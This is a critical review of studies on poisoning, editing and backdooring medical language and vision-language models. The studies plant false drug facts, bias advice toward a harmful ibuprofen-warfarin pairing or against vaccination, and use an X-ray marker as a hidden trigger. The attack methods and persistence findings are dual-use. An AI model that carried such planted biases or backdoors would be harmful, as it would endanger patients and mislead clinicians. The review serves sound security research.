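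One strange sample concerns Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks. Han and colleagues edited the model to give mosquito bites as the cause. The edited model then described mosquito bites as the main symptom and suggested treating the disease with medication to reduce the risk of being bitten.

In these samples, the edit made the model produce the planted words but not a consistent false account of the drug or disease. This would also explain why an edit linking aspirin to cancer made words such as "gene", "cell" and "chemotherapy" more frequent. GPT-J is an early model that was not trained to answer questions, so some of the confusion may not come from the edit. A doctor who read the full ramipril answer would probably notice something wrong, but a patient who read only its first sentence might not.

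### Fine-tuning and persistence

Han and colleagues also compared their rank-one edits with fine-tuning one MLP layer, either alone or together with the attention weights. The rank-one edits scored higher on all four measures: success on the original sentence, success after rewording, portability and locality. Han and colleagues regard this fine-tuning as similar to data poisoning. But the fine-tuning used the false statements themselves as training text, so the comparison favours the rank-one method in the same way as Meng and colleagues' earlier comparison did.

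Another experiment tested whether the false fact persists through a conversation. The researchers planted it, asked the models unrelated questions, and then repeated the original prompt. The models still gave the false answer. This result is largely expected, because a conversation doesn't change a model's weights. It shows only that the intervening text did not make the models return to the true answer.

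Whether an edit survives later training matters more to a hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model. Han and colleagues claim that edits do survive, but they describe no experiment in which they edited a model and then trained it further. Meditron would have suited such a test because its developers made it by training Llama-2 on medical text, but Han and colleagues edited the two models separately.

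### The licensing-exam test

Only one of the experiments used exam questions, many of which describe a patient. Han and colleagues took questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), removed those that require calculation, and created false statements relevant to the rest, 1,048 in all. After they edited Llama-3 with these statements, it answered 36.0% of the questions differently from the unedited model. Both versions always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling cannot explain the difference.

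The study presents this figure as evidence that the attack works, but the figure counts every changed answer, including any that went from wrong to right or changed to an option unrelated to the planted statement. The study does not report how many answers changed to the intended wrong one.

The paper also describes no control edit, such as a false statement about an unrelated drug, which would have shown how many answers change after any edit at all. It is also unclear whether the researchers tested the edits one at a time or put all 1,048 into a single model, which could have damaged the model badly. If each edit was relevant to its question, as intended, 64% of the answers stayed the same despite the edits.

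### Edits tested on new patient cases

In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied editing as a way to correct a model's medical errors. They built a test called MedEditBench from two collections of exam questions, including MedMCQA, which comes from Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams. For each model, they kept only the questions it got wrong, then edited in the right answers.

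The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 to write new patient cases that depend on the same facts, and again kept only those that the model being edited got wrong before the edit. A third set contains off-topic questions that this model had answered correctly. The new MedMCQA cases average 106 tokens, while questions in a common general-purpose editing benchmark average 12.

Chen and colleagues tested six editing methods on Llama models with three and eight billion weights and a Qwen model with seven billion. One method, AlphaEdit, is related to MEMIT but newer, and is designed to disturb existing associations less. Chen and colleagues edited layers 4 to 8, where edits worked best, and inferred that the models store medical knowledge there. Hase and colleagues' results undermine that inference.

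The table shows the results of editing only the answer into the larger Llama model. Each question has four options, so guessing would get 25% right.

| MedMCQA, share correct | Edited question, answer only | Edited question, reasoning first | New patient case, answer only | New patient case, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 29.6% | 46.6% | 22.0% | 41.6% |
| ROME | 52.8% | 32.7% | 25.2% | 29.6% |
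| MEMIT | 44.0% | 28.3% | 21.4% | 25.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 62.3% | 43.9% | 25.2% | 31.2% |

When it gave only an answer, the model edited with ROME got 52.8% of the edited questions right but did no better than guessing on the new cases. Each edit seems to have tied the answer to one question's wording without teaching the model a fact it could use elsewhere.

Edits worked less well on the questions they were made for when the model reasoned before answering. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit each lost between 16 and 20 percentage points on those questions, while gaining only 4 to 6 on the new cases. This is probably because a model writing out its reasoning draws on many associations that the edit didn't change, and these can lead it back to the old answer. In one case, Chen and colleagues inserted "gold" as the right answer, but the model's reasoning still leaned towards its earlier answer, "amalgam".

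The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning helps a model apply edited knowledge. With this reasoning, LoRA improved in both columns, but the other three methods improved only on the new cases.

Editing in an explanation along with the answer gave better results. The model wrote the explanation from a reference text. ROME's score after reasoning rose from 32.7% to 52.8% on the edited questions and from 29.6% to 44.7% on the new cases. LoRA reached 66.5% and 50.3%. These explanations were true and came from medical sources. An attacker would need an explanation that supports a falsehood and fits the rest of what the model has learned, and the study did not test whether that works equally well.

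The larger Llama model's percentages on the second collection, MedExQA, are consistent with a set of only 46 questions, so one question changes a score by about two percentage points.

### A substitute for the missing control

MedEditBench gives a rough idea of what a control edit might have shown in the USMLE experiment. After a single ROME edit, the eight-billion-weight Llama model got 37% to 38% of the off-topic questions wrong, having answered them all correctly before. That is close to the 36.0% of changed answers that Han and colleagues attribute to their planted facts.

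The edit is probably not responsible for all of this loss. Chen and colleagues also tested GRACE, a method that stores corrections outside the original weights and applies them only to inputs close to the stored ones. GRACE should hardly affect off-topic questions, yet the model got 19% to 24% of those wrong too. Some answers apparently change when the test conditions change slightly. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different questions and slightly different versions of Llama, but side effects and ordinary instability could still account for much of the 36.0%.

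If the USMLE experiment did put every edit into one model, the figure is even harder to interpret. When Chen and colleagues made 50 ROME edits one after another, the smaller Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 60.7% to 24.1%. After 50 MEMIT edits, both Llama models scored zero on trivia and math word problems, and produced nonsense such as random punctuation. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts with MEMIT, but in one batch and in a different model.

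A model can keep much of its ability after many edits. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, the larger Llama model solved 76.5% of the math problems, down from 77.9%, but its score on the medical parts of MMLU fell by about 9.5 points.

### Planted facts in longer chains of reasoning

The third study, *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tested malicious edits directly. It planted false facts in several models, then asked both simple questions and questions that require two to four steps. A two-step question might ask for the head of state of the country a person comes from. If an edit changes the person's country, the model's answer should change too.

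Few of the questions are medical. The benchmark includes 100 specialist facts spread over chemistry, biology, geology, physics and medicine, compared with 968 commonsense ones. Its results for ROME were as follows:

| Model | Edit success | Portability | Locality | Multi-step answers correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96.0% | 29.6% | 60.2% | 16.7% → 16.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 83.2% | 38.7% | 65.4% | 21.1% → 22.9% |
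| Llama-3 8B | 99.1% | 58.4% | 41.7% | 15.6% → 21.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 53.9% | 50.3% | 21.5% → 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.4% | 56.0% | 41.5% | 16.7% → 18.3% |

The edit success scores were already between 16% and 24% before any editing, probably because the scoring gives partial credit. Even so, ROME clearly planted the facts. In a separate test, the edited Llama-3 recalled every planted fact behind the multi-step questions, but it got only 21.0% of the final answers right, even though a question counted as correct if the model answered any one of several phrasings correctly.

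The nearest medical equivalent is a case where the model must work out the patient's condition, choose a class of drug, and then a drug within that class. A planted fact about one drug would affect at most one of these steps. These results suggest that the planted fact would often fail to change the final recommendation, although the benchmark contains no medical cases of this kind.

Mao and colleagues found commonsense falsehoods easier to plant than specialist ones, and more likely to affect related questions. They also found that edits imitating real changes in the world, such as a new officeholder, carried over better to related questions. Llama-3 edited with ROME answered 45.6% of the multi-step questions about these changes correctly. The researchers attribute the better results to plausibility. If they are right, a false claim that a guideline has changed might affect related answers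 more than an absurd claim about a drug would. But 76% of the questions about realistic changes need only two steps, compared with 38% of the others, which could explain at least part of the difference.

Repeated challenges during a conversation affected some edited models more than others. This qualifies the persistence result of Han and colleagues, because later messages can change the answer even though the planted fact stays in the weights.

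The WISE method did much better than ROME on simple questions, with 100% edit success, 98.6% portability and 100% locality on Llama-3. Mao and colleagues group WISE with methods that insert text into the prompt, while Chen and colleagues describe it as adding side layers to the model. If Chen and colleagues are right, a WISE-edited model would have a different structure from the original. The benchmark's results for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 come from methods that work through the prompt, so they are not evidence about the effects of altering weights.

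### Why the success rates differ so much

In one study, ROME succeeded in 99.1% of tests on Llama-3. In another, it succeeded in 32.7% or 52.8% of tests on a slightly later Llama model of the same size, so model size cannot explain the gap. The tasks differed much more than the models. A completion test names the subject and stops just before the word the edit is meant to produce. An exam question of fifty tokens may have no single subject for the editing method to target, and the model has to choose among four options, possibly after several sentences of reasoning.

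The studies also differed in the facts they edited. Before any edit, GPT-J rated the true ending above the false one for about 98% of the facts in the preprint by Han and colleagues, so these were mostly elementary. Chen and colleagues chose questions that their models got wrong and inserted true answers, whereas the other two studies inserted false ones. None of the three tried inserting both true and false answers for the same questions, so their results don't show whether a falsehood is easier or harder to insert than a correction.

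The studies disagree more seriously about side effects. Han and colleagues claim that an edit preserves the model's behaviour in all other domains, based partly on its unchanged ability to predict ordinary text. But in tests by Mao and colleagues, after a ROME edit, Llama-3 kept only 41.7% of the answers that should have stayed the same. Meng and colleagues reported 78.9% for GPT-J, but they only required the true answer to remain more probable than the false one. An edit can evidently change many individual answers while average measures stay almost the same.

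The results for fine-tuning also conflict. Han and colleagues found it worse than rank-one editing on every measure, including portability. In MedEditBench, however, LoRA beat ROME by 12 points on new patient cases when the model reasoned first. Mao and colleagues found something similar in two of their five models, Llama-3 and Qwen. Fine-tuned Llama-3 recalled only 57.4% of the planted facts but got 36.7% of the multi-step answers right, compared with 21.0% after ROME. Qwen showed the same pattern, while ROME was slightly ahead in the other three models. Fine-tuning may therefore be less precise but better at influencing a model's reasoning, at least in some newer models.

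This matters for hospitals because many current models, including the DeepSeek-R1 that Bonn runs, reason at length before they answer. None of the three studies edited such a model, or any model with more than eight billion weights. MedEditBench suggests that a simple rank-one edit would be weaker in a reasoning model, but its evidence comes from small models that the researchers prompted to explain their answers.

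All three studies also planted definite answers. None tried to shift a model's preference between acceptable treatments.

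## Experiments that fine-tune a model to favour a drug or test

Fine-tuning on a thousand biased examples can make a language model recommend the same drugs or scans to most patients. In the main medical study of this method, Yang and colleagues shifted the advice of all eight models in their main comparison, including two commercial ones. They measured how often a model recommends something across many patients, which a company promoting a drug would care about, whereas the editing studies counted planted facts. But most of the shifts were too large and indiscriminate to pass for a preference between acceptable treatments.

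### Training on biased answers

Yang and colleagues started with 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from critical-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They used GPT-4 to condense the notes from an average of 4,042 tokens to 696, then used 1,000 of the summaries for training and the other 200 for testing. They later repeated the GPT-4o tests on full-length notes, and the results hardly changed.

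For each patient, GPT-4 had to name a diagnosis and a drug, list the tests needed, and decide whether to recommend a Covid-19 vaccine. It did each task twice, once normally and once under a hidden instruction to give the answer an attacker would want. Under that instruction, it was to include ibuprofen together with warfarin in its drug answers, include a fixed set of scans in its test answers, and give a reason why the patient's condition made vaccination unwise.

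The researchers then fine-tuned models on the biased answers but left out the instruction that had produced them. A model trained this way gives the attacker's answer to an ordinary question, with nothing suspicious in the prompt. They also fine-tuned other copies on the normal answers to the same notes. These copies serve as controls, which are needed because any fine-tuning changes a model's advice to some extent. The licensing-exam experiment by Han and colleagues had no comparable control.

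The researchers fine-tuned the commercial models through Microsoft Azure's fine-tuning service, which evidently accepted the biased examples. They trained LoRA adapters for the open-weight models, and a single graphics card was enough for two of the smaller models.

### How far the recommendations moved

The table shows the share of test patients who received each recommendation from the three most capable models.

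| Recommendation | Model | Original | Fine-tuned on normal answers | Fine-tuned on poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful drug combination | GPT-4o | 1.00% | 0.50% | 60.20% |
| | GPT-4 | 0.50% | 1.00% | 77.11% |
| | Llama-3.3 70B | 3.00% | 5.47% | 94.53% |
| Covid-19 vaccine | GPT-4o | 88.06% | 99.50% | 20.40% |
| | GPT-4 | 100.00% | 99.50% | 2.49% |
| | Llama-3.3 70B | 99.50% | 100.00% | 12.94% |
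| MRI scan | GPT-4o | 29.85% | 45.50% | 97.01% |
| | GPT-4 | 24.88% | 21.89% | 85.07% |
| | Llama-3.3 70B | 36.00% | 46.77% | 98.01% |

With about 200 test patients, each figure is uncertain by up to seven percentage points either way, which is far too little to explain the differences between the last two columns. In the other five models, the drug figure after poisoning ranged from 74% to 91%, compared with at most 1.5% in their clean controls.

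The original models' rates were close to those in real practice. In the patients' actual notes, the rates were 30% for an MRI and 0.5% for the harmful combination, according to the first version of *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024).

Comparison with the controls changes the estimated size of some of these effects. GPT-4o's MRI rate rose by 67 points after poisoning, but it also rose by 16 points after training on normal answers, so the biased content accounts for about 51. For Llama-2 70B, the original model recommended vaccination to 8% of patients, the clean control to 87%, and the poisoned copy to 2%. Comparing the poisoned copy with the original would show a drop of about five points and miss nearly all of the effect. Harmless fine-tuning alone raised this model's vaccination rate by almost 80 points, so a large change is not in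 itself a sign of tampering.

Yang and colleagues found manipulated answers that recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. A doctor would probably catch these errors, but the models also gave plausible reasons for their wrong conclusions, which makes the errors harder for a non-specialist to see.

Fine-tuning also worked on PMC-Llama, a model that has extra training on medical text but follows instructions poorly. A hidden instruction in the prompt raised its rate of harmful combinations only from 2.5% to 11%, but fine-tuning raised it to 74%.

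The models may only have imitated their training answers. GPT-4 itself recommended the combination to 81% of the test patients when it received the hidden instruction. The researchers state in the paper's *Peer Review File*, published by Nature Communications, that they did not select among the generated answers. If GPT-4 complied equally often on the training notes, about a fifth of the "poisoned" drug answers lacked the combination. The fine-tuned copies of GPT-4 and of the two larger Llama-2 models recommended the combination to 77% to 81% of patients, which is about the rate that imitating those answers would produce.

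### What the drug figure counts

In their results, Yang and colleagues describe the drug outcome as the share of patients for whom the model recommends a harmful combination, but in their methods they describe the aim as making the model prescribe ibuprofen more often. They do not give a rule for scoring an answer.

Both descriptions fit the training answers, which paired ibuprofen with warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding. GPT-4o's 60.20% therefore most likely means that it recommended the planted pair to 121 of about 200 patients. If the researchers counted ibuprofen alone, the model may have recommended the pair to fewer than 121 patients, but not to more.

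On either reading, the figure doesn't show that a model came to prefer ibuprofen to another painkiller. The instruction used to produce the biased answers was to add the pair to whatever else the patient needed, and the study does not report whether the rest of the prescription changed.

The missing rule matters more because an earlier version of the study contained a scoring error, which the researchers found and corrected after a referee for Nature Communications found the vaccine figures puzzling. The journal's table also misprints the poisoned PMC-Llama's MRI rate as 7.06%. The correct figure must be 87.06%, which appears in the version that Yang and colleagues posted in December 2024 and fits the table's confidence interval of 82% to 91%.

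Yang and colleagues also report an attack success rate, defined as the share of positive predictions at baseline that the attack altered. This definition suits the vaccination task, where the attacker wants to turn a yes into a no, but not the drug and scan tasks, where the attacker wants to turn a no into a yes. The recommendation rates in the table avoid this problem.

### Why the share of poisoned samples matters

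In the results above, every training example was biased. The researchers also trained models on mixtures of biased and normal answers. As the biased share grew, the models recommended the vaccine less often, and the drug combination and the scans more often. The effect levelled off at about 75% biased examples for CT and X-ray, but kept growing for vaccination and ultrasound.

Imitation of the training answers would explain most of this pattern. GPT-4's clean control recommended an MRI to 22% of patients and its poisoned copy to 85%. A copy trained on equal numbers of normal and biased answers would recommend one to about 53% if it reproduced that mixture. The CT and X-ray results fit this explanation less well, because making a quarter of the training answers normal lowered the rate only slightly below that of the fully poisoned copy.

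In the first version of the study, Yang and colleagues contrasted their results with attacks outside medicine, which reached their full effect when no more than 10% of the samples were poisoned. They concluded that complex medical tasks are harder to poison. Their design could also explain the difference, because each normal answer in the mixture responded to exactly the question the attacker was targeting, and so trained the model directly against the biased answer. A fairer test would mix the poisoned samples into a large set of unrelated medical questions.

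One referee for Nature Communications objected that training on 100% poisoned samples is "quite extreme" and that an attacker would have to replace the whole training set or swap the deployed model. The researchers replied that an attacker could fine-tune an existing model and distribute the altered weights for others to adopt. The reply is convincing when the attacker publishes a model or an adapter, because they choose all the training examples. The objection is stronger when the attacker slips examples into a hospital's own fine-tuning data, because they might control only a small share of it, and a small share had less effect in these experiments.

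### Newer and larger models were no safer

Llama-3.3 70B was the most affected model on the drug task, at 95%, while the older Llama-2 70B reached 81%. Greater size did not consistently reduce the effect either, as the Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights reached 91%, but those with 13 billion and 70 billion were almost level. Yang and colleagues found that the effect grew with the share of poisoned samples similarly across Llama models of different sizes.

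They also conclude that GPT-4o is no more robust than GPT-4, but the evidence is mixed. Relative to its clean control, GPT-4o's recommendation rates changed by fewer percentage points than GPT-4's for the drug, the vaccine and all four types of scan. For the scans, this is partly because the GPT-4o control already recommended them more often, so there was less room for an increase. After poisoning, GPT-4o recommended every type of scan more often than GPT-4 did.

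It is also unclear how much newer GPT-4o was than GPT-4. Yang and colleagues reported identical GPT-4 figures in their December 2024 preprint and in the journal, but they listed a GPT-4 version from June 2023 in the preprint and one from April 2024 in the journal. The gap could therefore be eleven months or one month.

Yang and colleagues suggest that newer models remain vulnerable because they keep the same basic transformer design, a weakness that better training data and larger size do not fix. They add that Llama-3.3's heavily filtered training data may have left it brittle, though they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning trains a model to answer as its examples do. A more capable model should therefore learn biased examples at least as well as a weaker one, unless the vendor screens the examples or has trained the model to resist them.

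All of these models are from earlier generations, and none reasons at length before answering. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning led edited models back towards their old answers. This finding might not apply here, since fine-tuning on patient notes can also teach a model the justification for a biased answer. The vaccine task taught such a justification, but it did not use a reasoning model.

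### Patients from published case reports

Yang and colleagues also tested the poisoned models on 200 patient summaries from PMC-Patients, a collection of 167,000 taken from published articles. They report similar behaviour on these summaries, which differ in style and content from hospital notes. The first version of the study gives figures for two older models, in which the imaging effect carried over much better than the drug effect.

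| Poisoned model | Drug combination, hospital notes | Drug combination, case reports | MRI, hospital notes | MRI, case reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 51.74% | 14.14% | 80.10% | 85.35% |
| Llama-2 7B | 83.08% | 50.75% | 84.58% | 88.44% |

The drug rates on case reports are still far above those of the clean controls, which were at most 0.5%, but the effect on GPT-3.5-turbo shrank by almost three quarters. The MRI rates are high, but even the clean controls recommended an MRI to 44% and 52% of these patients.

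A published case often includes the treatment and its outcome, so a model may repeat the drug that the patient received. Yang and colleagues found that a hidden instruction did little to turn GPT-4 against vaccination in these cases, and they suggest that knowing the patients' outcomes left less room to speculate about complications. A hospital that tested a suspect model only on published cases could therefore underestimate what the model would do with the hospital's own notes.

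### Mesna in place of Tylenol

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona tried both poisoning and editing on BioGPT, which has the GPT-2 design and was trained on biomedical text. They attacked the original model and a copy they had first fine-tuned on 65,000 de-identified notes about breast cancer patients. With advice from an oncologist, they wrote 44 test questions about treatment and side effects, then expanded them to 1,936 question-and-answer pairs by adding synonyms.

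In Das and colleagues' main example, the attacker wants the model to recommend mesna instead of Tylenol (paracetamol) for pain. Mesna protects the bladder from certain chemotherapy drugs and is not a painkiller. They call "mesna" a "trigger word", but it is the word the attacker wants in the answer, not a backdoor trigger in the question.

To test poisoning, Das and colleagues fine-tuned BioGPT on fluent answers that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote to include the attacker's term. They assume this attacker never sees the weights and can only add examples to the training data. To test editing, they used ROME to replace the link between pain and Tylenol with one between pain and mesna.

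The poisoned model's sample answer would be more persuasive to a patient than the edited model's, because it joined a false recommendation to a true fact about the drug. When Das and colleagues asked the poisoned model what to prescribe for diarrhoea, its answer was mesna, described as a common choice for this side effect. The right answer was loperamide. The response included a correct explanation that mesna binds toxic breakdown products and protects the bladder lining, but ended with the claim that this reduces the risk of diarrhoea. When asked about nausea, the edited model produced something like a line from a patient's drug orders, with mesna listed next to prochlorperazine, a real anti-nausea drug, and no explanation.

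The researchers picked these individual examples, and only one comes from an edited model. Their measurements add little support for the comparison. Das and colleagues report that poisoned models used the attacker's terms much more often than clean ones, but they show the rates only in a chart and make no such claim for the edited models. They also measured how much the wording of the answers overlapped with that of the correct answers. For the breast cancer copy, this score was 1.00 before any attack, 0.73 after poisoning and 0.31 after editing.

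The score should fall when an attack works, because a wrong drug name does not match the right one, so the low score does not necessarily support the researchers' interpretation that editing produces less coherent text. Their separate coherence measure, the similarity between question and answer, was highest for the edited models, although they describe it as lower. A score of 1.00 with no variation is also hard to believe, because it would mean that a small model reproduced the reference wording every time. The study supports the claim that both methods can insert a drug into BioGPT's answers, but not a precise ranking of the two.

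### Poison in the pre-training data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated the poisoning of The Pile, a popular public dataset for pre-training language models. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, which was AI-generated according to NYU Langone, the researchers' institution. Models trained on the result were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they matched clean models on standard medical benchmarks. Such a small share of a pre-training dataset can contain as much text as an entirely poisoned fine-tuning set. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, while the 1,000 training summaries that Yang and colleagues used contain about 700,000, not counting the answers. Alber and colleagues made models more error-prone in general, whereas Yang and colleagues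 made them recommend particular drugs and scans.

### Fine-tuning compared with editing a single fact

Editing a model's weights directly requires access to them, whereas a customer of a vendor's fine-tuning service can change the model without seeing its weights. An attacker who supplies part of the training data needs even less access but has less control over the result. Guarding the weight file therefore protects a hospital against direct edits, but not against bad examples in the data it uses for fine-tuning.

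Editing needs far fewer examples than fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 answers for each task, while ROME edits a model using a single statement. They varied the share of poisoned answers but did not look for the smallest number that would work, so the number needed could be much lower. Because GPT-4 wrote all the answers, the difference in effort is smaller than the difference in the number of examples.

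The two methods also affect different prompts. A ROME edit affects prompts that name its subject, whereas fine-tuning in Yang and colleagues' study affected a type of question, such as which tests a patient needs, whatever the patient's condition. The effect also carried over to patients who were not in the training data, while rank-one edits carried over poorly in Chen and colleagues' tests. However, each task used the same wording in training and testing, and rewording the input weakened the effect, especially in GPT-4o.

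Side effects are harder to compare. GPT-4o's scores on three sets of medical questions differed by at most 6.5 points between clean and poisoned copies, and usually by less than four, but such scores would not show whether closely related advice had changed. For example, the study did not test whether a model trained to discourage Covid-19 vaccination would also discourage flu vaccination. The editing studies did ask about related subjects and found many of the unintended changes there.

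Fine-tuning looks much better suited to shifting a preference than ROME, which pushes one answer towards certainty. A fine-tuned model learns how often each answer occurs in its training set, and the mixtures of normal and biased answers produced intermediate effects. To get a hypertension drug recommended to 60 patients in 100 instead of 30, an attacker might need only a training set in which roughly 60% of the answers recommend it.

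A drug company would want a model to recommend its product more often only among patients for whom it is a reasonable choice. Limiting the change to those patients is the hardest part, and no study has tried it. Yang and colleagues trained their models to make the same recommendation to every patient, including those it would harm. Their imaging results come closest, because many patients can reasonably have an MRI and the original models already recommended one to about a third of patients. But the researchers did not check how many of the additional scans a doctor could have justified.

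## Experiments on models that read medical images

Researchers have trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, to recommend a medicine with a made-up name whenever a certain mark appears on a chest X-ray. The rest of the evidence comes from studies that edit such models to test how well their errors can be corrected. The edits usually change the answer they target. They often change other answers about images too, but they have much less effect on answers to related questions, such as how to treat the disease in the picture.

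### Where an edit can enter

Most of these models have three parts. In the notation that Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) use in *BadToken*, the answer is

y = Ψ(Λ(Φ(m)), I)

where m is the image and I is the written question. The image encoder Φ turns the image into vectors that represent what it shows. The connector Λ, also called a projector, converts these into the kind of vectors that the language model Ψ uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the question. Developers usually take an existing encoder and an existing language model and train the connector to join them. The language model is by far the largest part. LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model that appears in several of these studies, has about 0.3 billion weights in its encoder and seven billion in its language model, according to Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *MedMKEB*.

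Changing the encoder or the connector can affect the answer to any question about an image, because every image passes through both. It doesn't affect answers to questions without an image, which go only through the language model. Changing the language model can affect answers to both kinds of question.

It is hard to predict whether an edit to the language model will still work when a concept appears in an image instead of text. Suppose someone makes a rank-one edit with "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) as the subject and a false treatment as the object. The model gives the false treatment when the edited layer receives a key similar to the one for those written words. But a radiologist might upload an X-ray and ask how to treat the patient without naming the condition. The vectors from the connector might produce a similar key, since the language model was trained to discuss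 images in words, or they might produce a quite different one.

The model's own words could also activate the edit. If the model first describes the X-ray and writes "pleural effusion", it then processes those words as text, which can trigger the edit. The edit might therefore work when the model writes a full report but fail when it replies with only a drug name. This follows from how rank-one edits work, but none of the studies below tested it.

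Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MultiMedEdit*, froze the encoders and edited only the language models. In one case, LLaVA-OneVision wrongly chose a disease of the large blood vessels when asked about a liver image. After the edit, it chose the right option, which linked the liver's appearance to metabolic disease. So editing the language model is enough to change an answer about an image. But the benchmark contains only image questions, and the edit was probably made with one, so the case does not show that an edit made with text alone would change answers about images.

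### A backdoor in a chest X-ray model

Yuan and colleagues assume that the attacker develops or hosts the model. For their medical test, they took 2,000 chest X-rays from a public collection and had GPT-4 write descriptions of them. The trigger was a letter L like those used to mark the patient's left side on X-rays. They trained the model to describe each image as usual and, if the L was present, to add the sentence "You should use the medicine 'badtoken'".

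The sentence appeared for 49 of 50 test images with the L trigger (98%) and for one of 50 without it. The original model never produced the sentence, with or without the L. The trigger therefore works because training changed the weights, not because it acts as an instruction hidden in the picture, which might also steer an unaltered model.

With only 50 images, the rate of false activations is uncertain and could be as high as about one in ten.

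The test shows that a mark in an X-ray can make a model add a chosen sentence about medication to an otherwise normal description. A real drug's name would probably be no harder to insert, since the model only has to reproduce a fixed sentence. In tests on ordinary photographs, five other planted sentences, including a web address and an invented claim about a sportsman, appeared in 99% to 100% of LLaVA's descriptions when the trigger was present.

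The test didn't change a medical association, because the model added the same sentence whatever the X-ray showed. In the published example, it had just described a normal chest. Yuan and colleagues checked only whether the sentence appeared. The medicine doesn't exist, so they had no reason to check whether it suited the patient. The test doesn't show whether a model could recommend a real drug only to patients with the right disease, or whether a radiologist would believe the recommendation.

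Side markers are common on real X-rays, so an attacker who uses one as the trigger would not need to tamper with any patient's images. But the sentence could then appear for so many patients that someone would soon ask about it. Real markers also differ in shape and position, and Yuan and colleagues do not report how the model responds to other versions of the L.

Another of their attacks is closer to changing a drug recommendation. When the trigger is present, it replaces one chosen word with another and leaves the rest of the description unchanged. With a small logo as the trigger, LLaVA called dogs cats in 98% of its descriptions of test photographs. A medical version could replace one drug's name with another's, though they did not test this. One altered description mentions "a lush green elephant tree filled with ripe elephants", because the model replaced "apple" but kept the words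 around it. A replaced drug name could likewise appear with the original drug's dose, which might be wrong for the new drug.

Yuan and colleagues trained the model to produce the altered output for triggered images and normal output for clean ones, while keeping its image vectors close to those of the original model. Without the part of the training that preserved normal output, the planted sentence appeared in every description, including those of clean images. When they froze the encoder and trained only the language model and connector, the backdoor could still be planted, but much less reliably. Success fell from 98% to 26% for replaced words and from 100% to 48% for added sentences.

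A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model might unknowingly remove a backdoor that adds a sentence to the model's output. In tests on ordinary photographs, three rounds of training on 500 clean examples reduced this backdoor's success rate to zero. A backdoor that replaces a word still worked in 98% of triggered cases after the same training, and in 87% after training on 2,000 clean examples. By then the replacement word also appeared for 30% of untriggered images, up from 1%, so fine-tuning made the backdoor easier to notice but did not remove it. The results for the added sentence need checking, because the quality scores beside them are identical to those in a table about a different experiment.

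Hanif and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, attacked simpler medical models, which match an image to the most suitable of several written labels and don't recommend treatments. They left the original weights frozen and trained a few prompt vectors, which go in front of the label text, along with a faint noise pattern that serves as the trigger. The attack worked on four models and six collections of medical images. BAPLe shows that learned prompt vectors, which a hospital might download to adapt a model to its own task, can introduce a backdoor even when the main weight file is genuine.

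No published study appears to have tested a malicious edit to a drug association in a medical vision-language model. Han and colleagues planted their false drug facts in models that read only text. The studies below were designed to improve editing as a way to repair models, so they are indirect evidence of what an attacker could do.

### Planting a false diagnosis

Xu and colleagues tested edits on three general models and three medical ones, using 6,987 questions about medical images. Their purpose was benign, but each edit replaced the right answer to a question with the wrong option most similar to it. In one example, the edit changed the diagnosis for a marked area of a chest X-ray from the correct one, a pulmonary nodule (a small spot on the lung that can be a sign of cancer), to pleural effusion.

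Xu and colleagues name OmniMedVQA as the source of the questions in their preprint, but GMAI-MMBench in the AAAI-26 conference version. The single-edit results are identical in both versions, so one of the two descriptions is presumably a mistake.

The table shows how the medical models performed after a single edit. Reliability is the share of edited questions that received the planted answer. The next column gives that share when the question came with a different image of the same condition. Text and image locality are the shares of unrelated answers that did not change. MEND uses thousands of practice edits to train a small extra network that converts one new example into a weight change.

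| Model | What the edit changed | Reliability | New image, same condition | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomed-Qwen2-VL | Language model, by fine-tuning | 100.0% | 100.0% | 45.9% | 32.4% |
| | Image encoder, by fine-tuning | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| | Language model, by MEND | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 92.8% |
| LLaVA-Med | Language model, by fine-tuning | 94.5% | 90.5% | 8.6% | 3.4% |
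| | Connector, by fine-tuning | 68.7% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 3.5% |
| | Language model, by MEND | 97.6% | 97.2% | 93.7% | 57.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | Language model, by fine-tuning | 100.0% | 100.0% | 34.4% | 35.8% |
| | Connector, by fine-tuning | 93.9% | 92.6% | 97.9% | 43.0% |
| | Language model, by MEND | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 87.0% |

Editing LLaVA-Med's connector had the effect its architecture would suggest. No text-only answers changed, because those questions bypass the connector, but 96.5% of unrelated image answers did. The same reasoning doesn't explain the result of editing Biomed-Qwen2-VL's encoder. Text-only questions should bypass the encoder too, yet 98.8% of those answers changed. Perhaps the edit altered more than the paper lists.

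Xu and colleagues also tested whether the planted answers persisted when they added misleading material to some questions, such as an appeal to a World Health Organization guideline or a symptom that suggested a different answer. After a MEND edit, the three medical models still gave the planted answer to between 90% and 96% of these questions.

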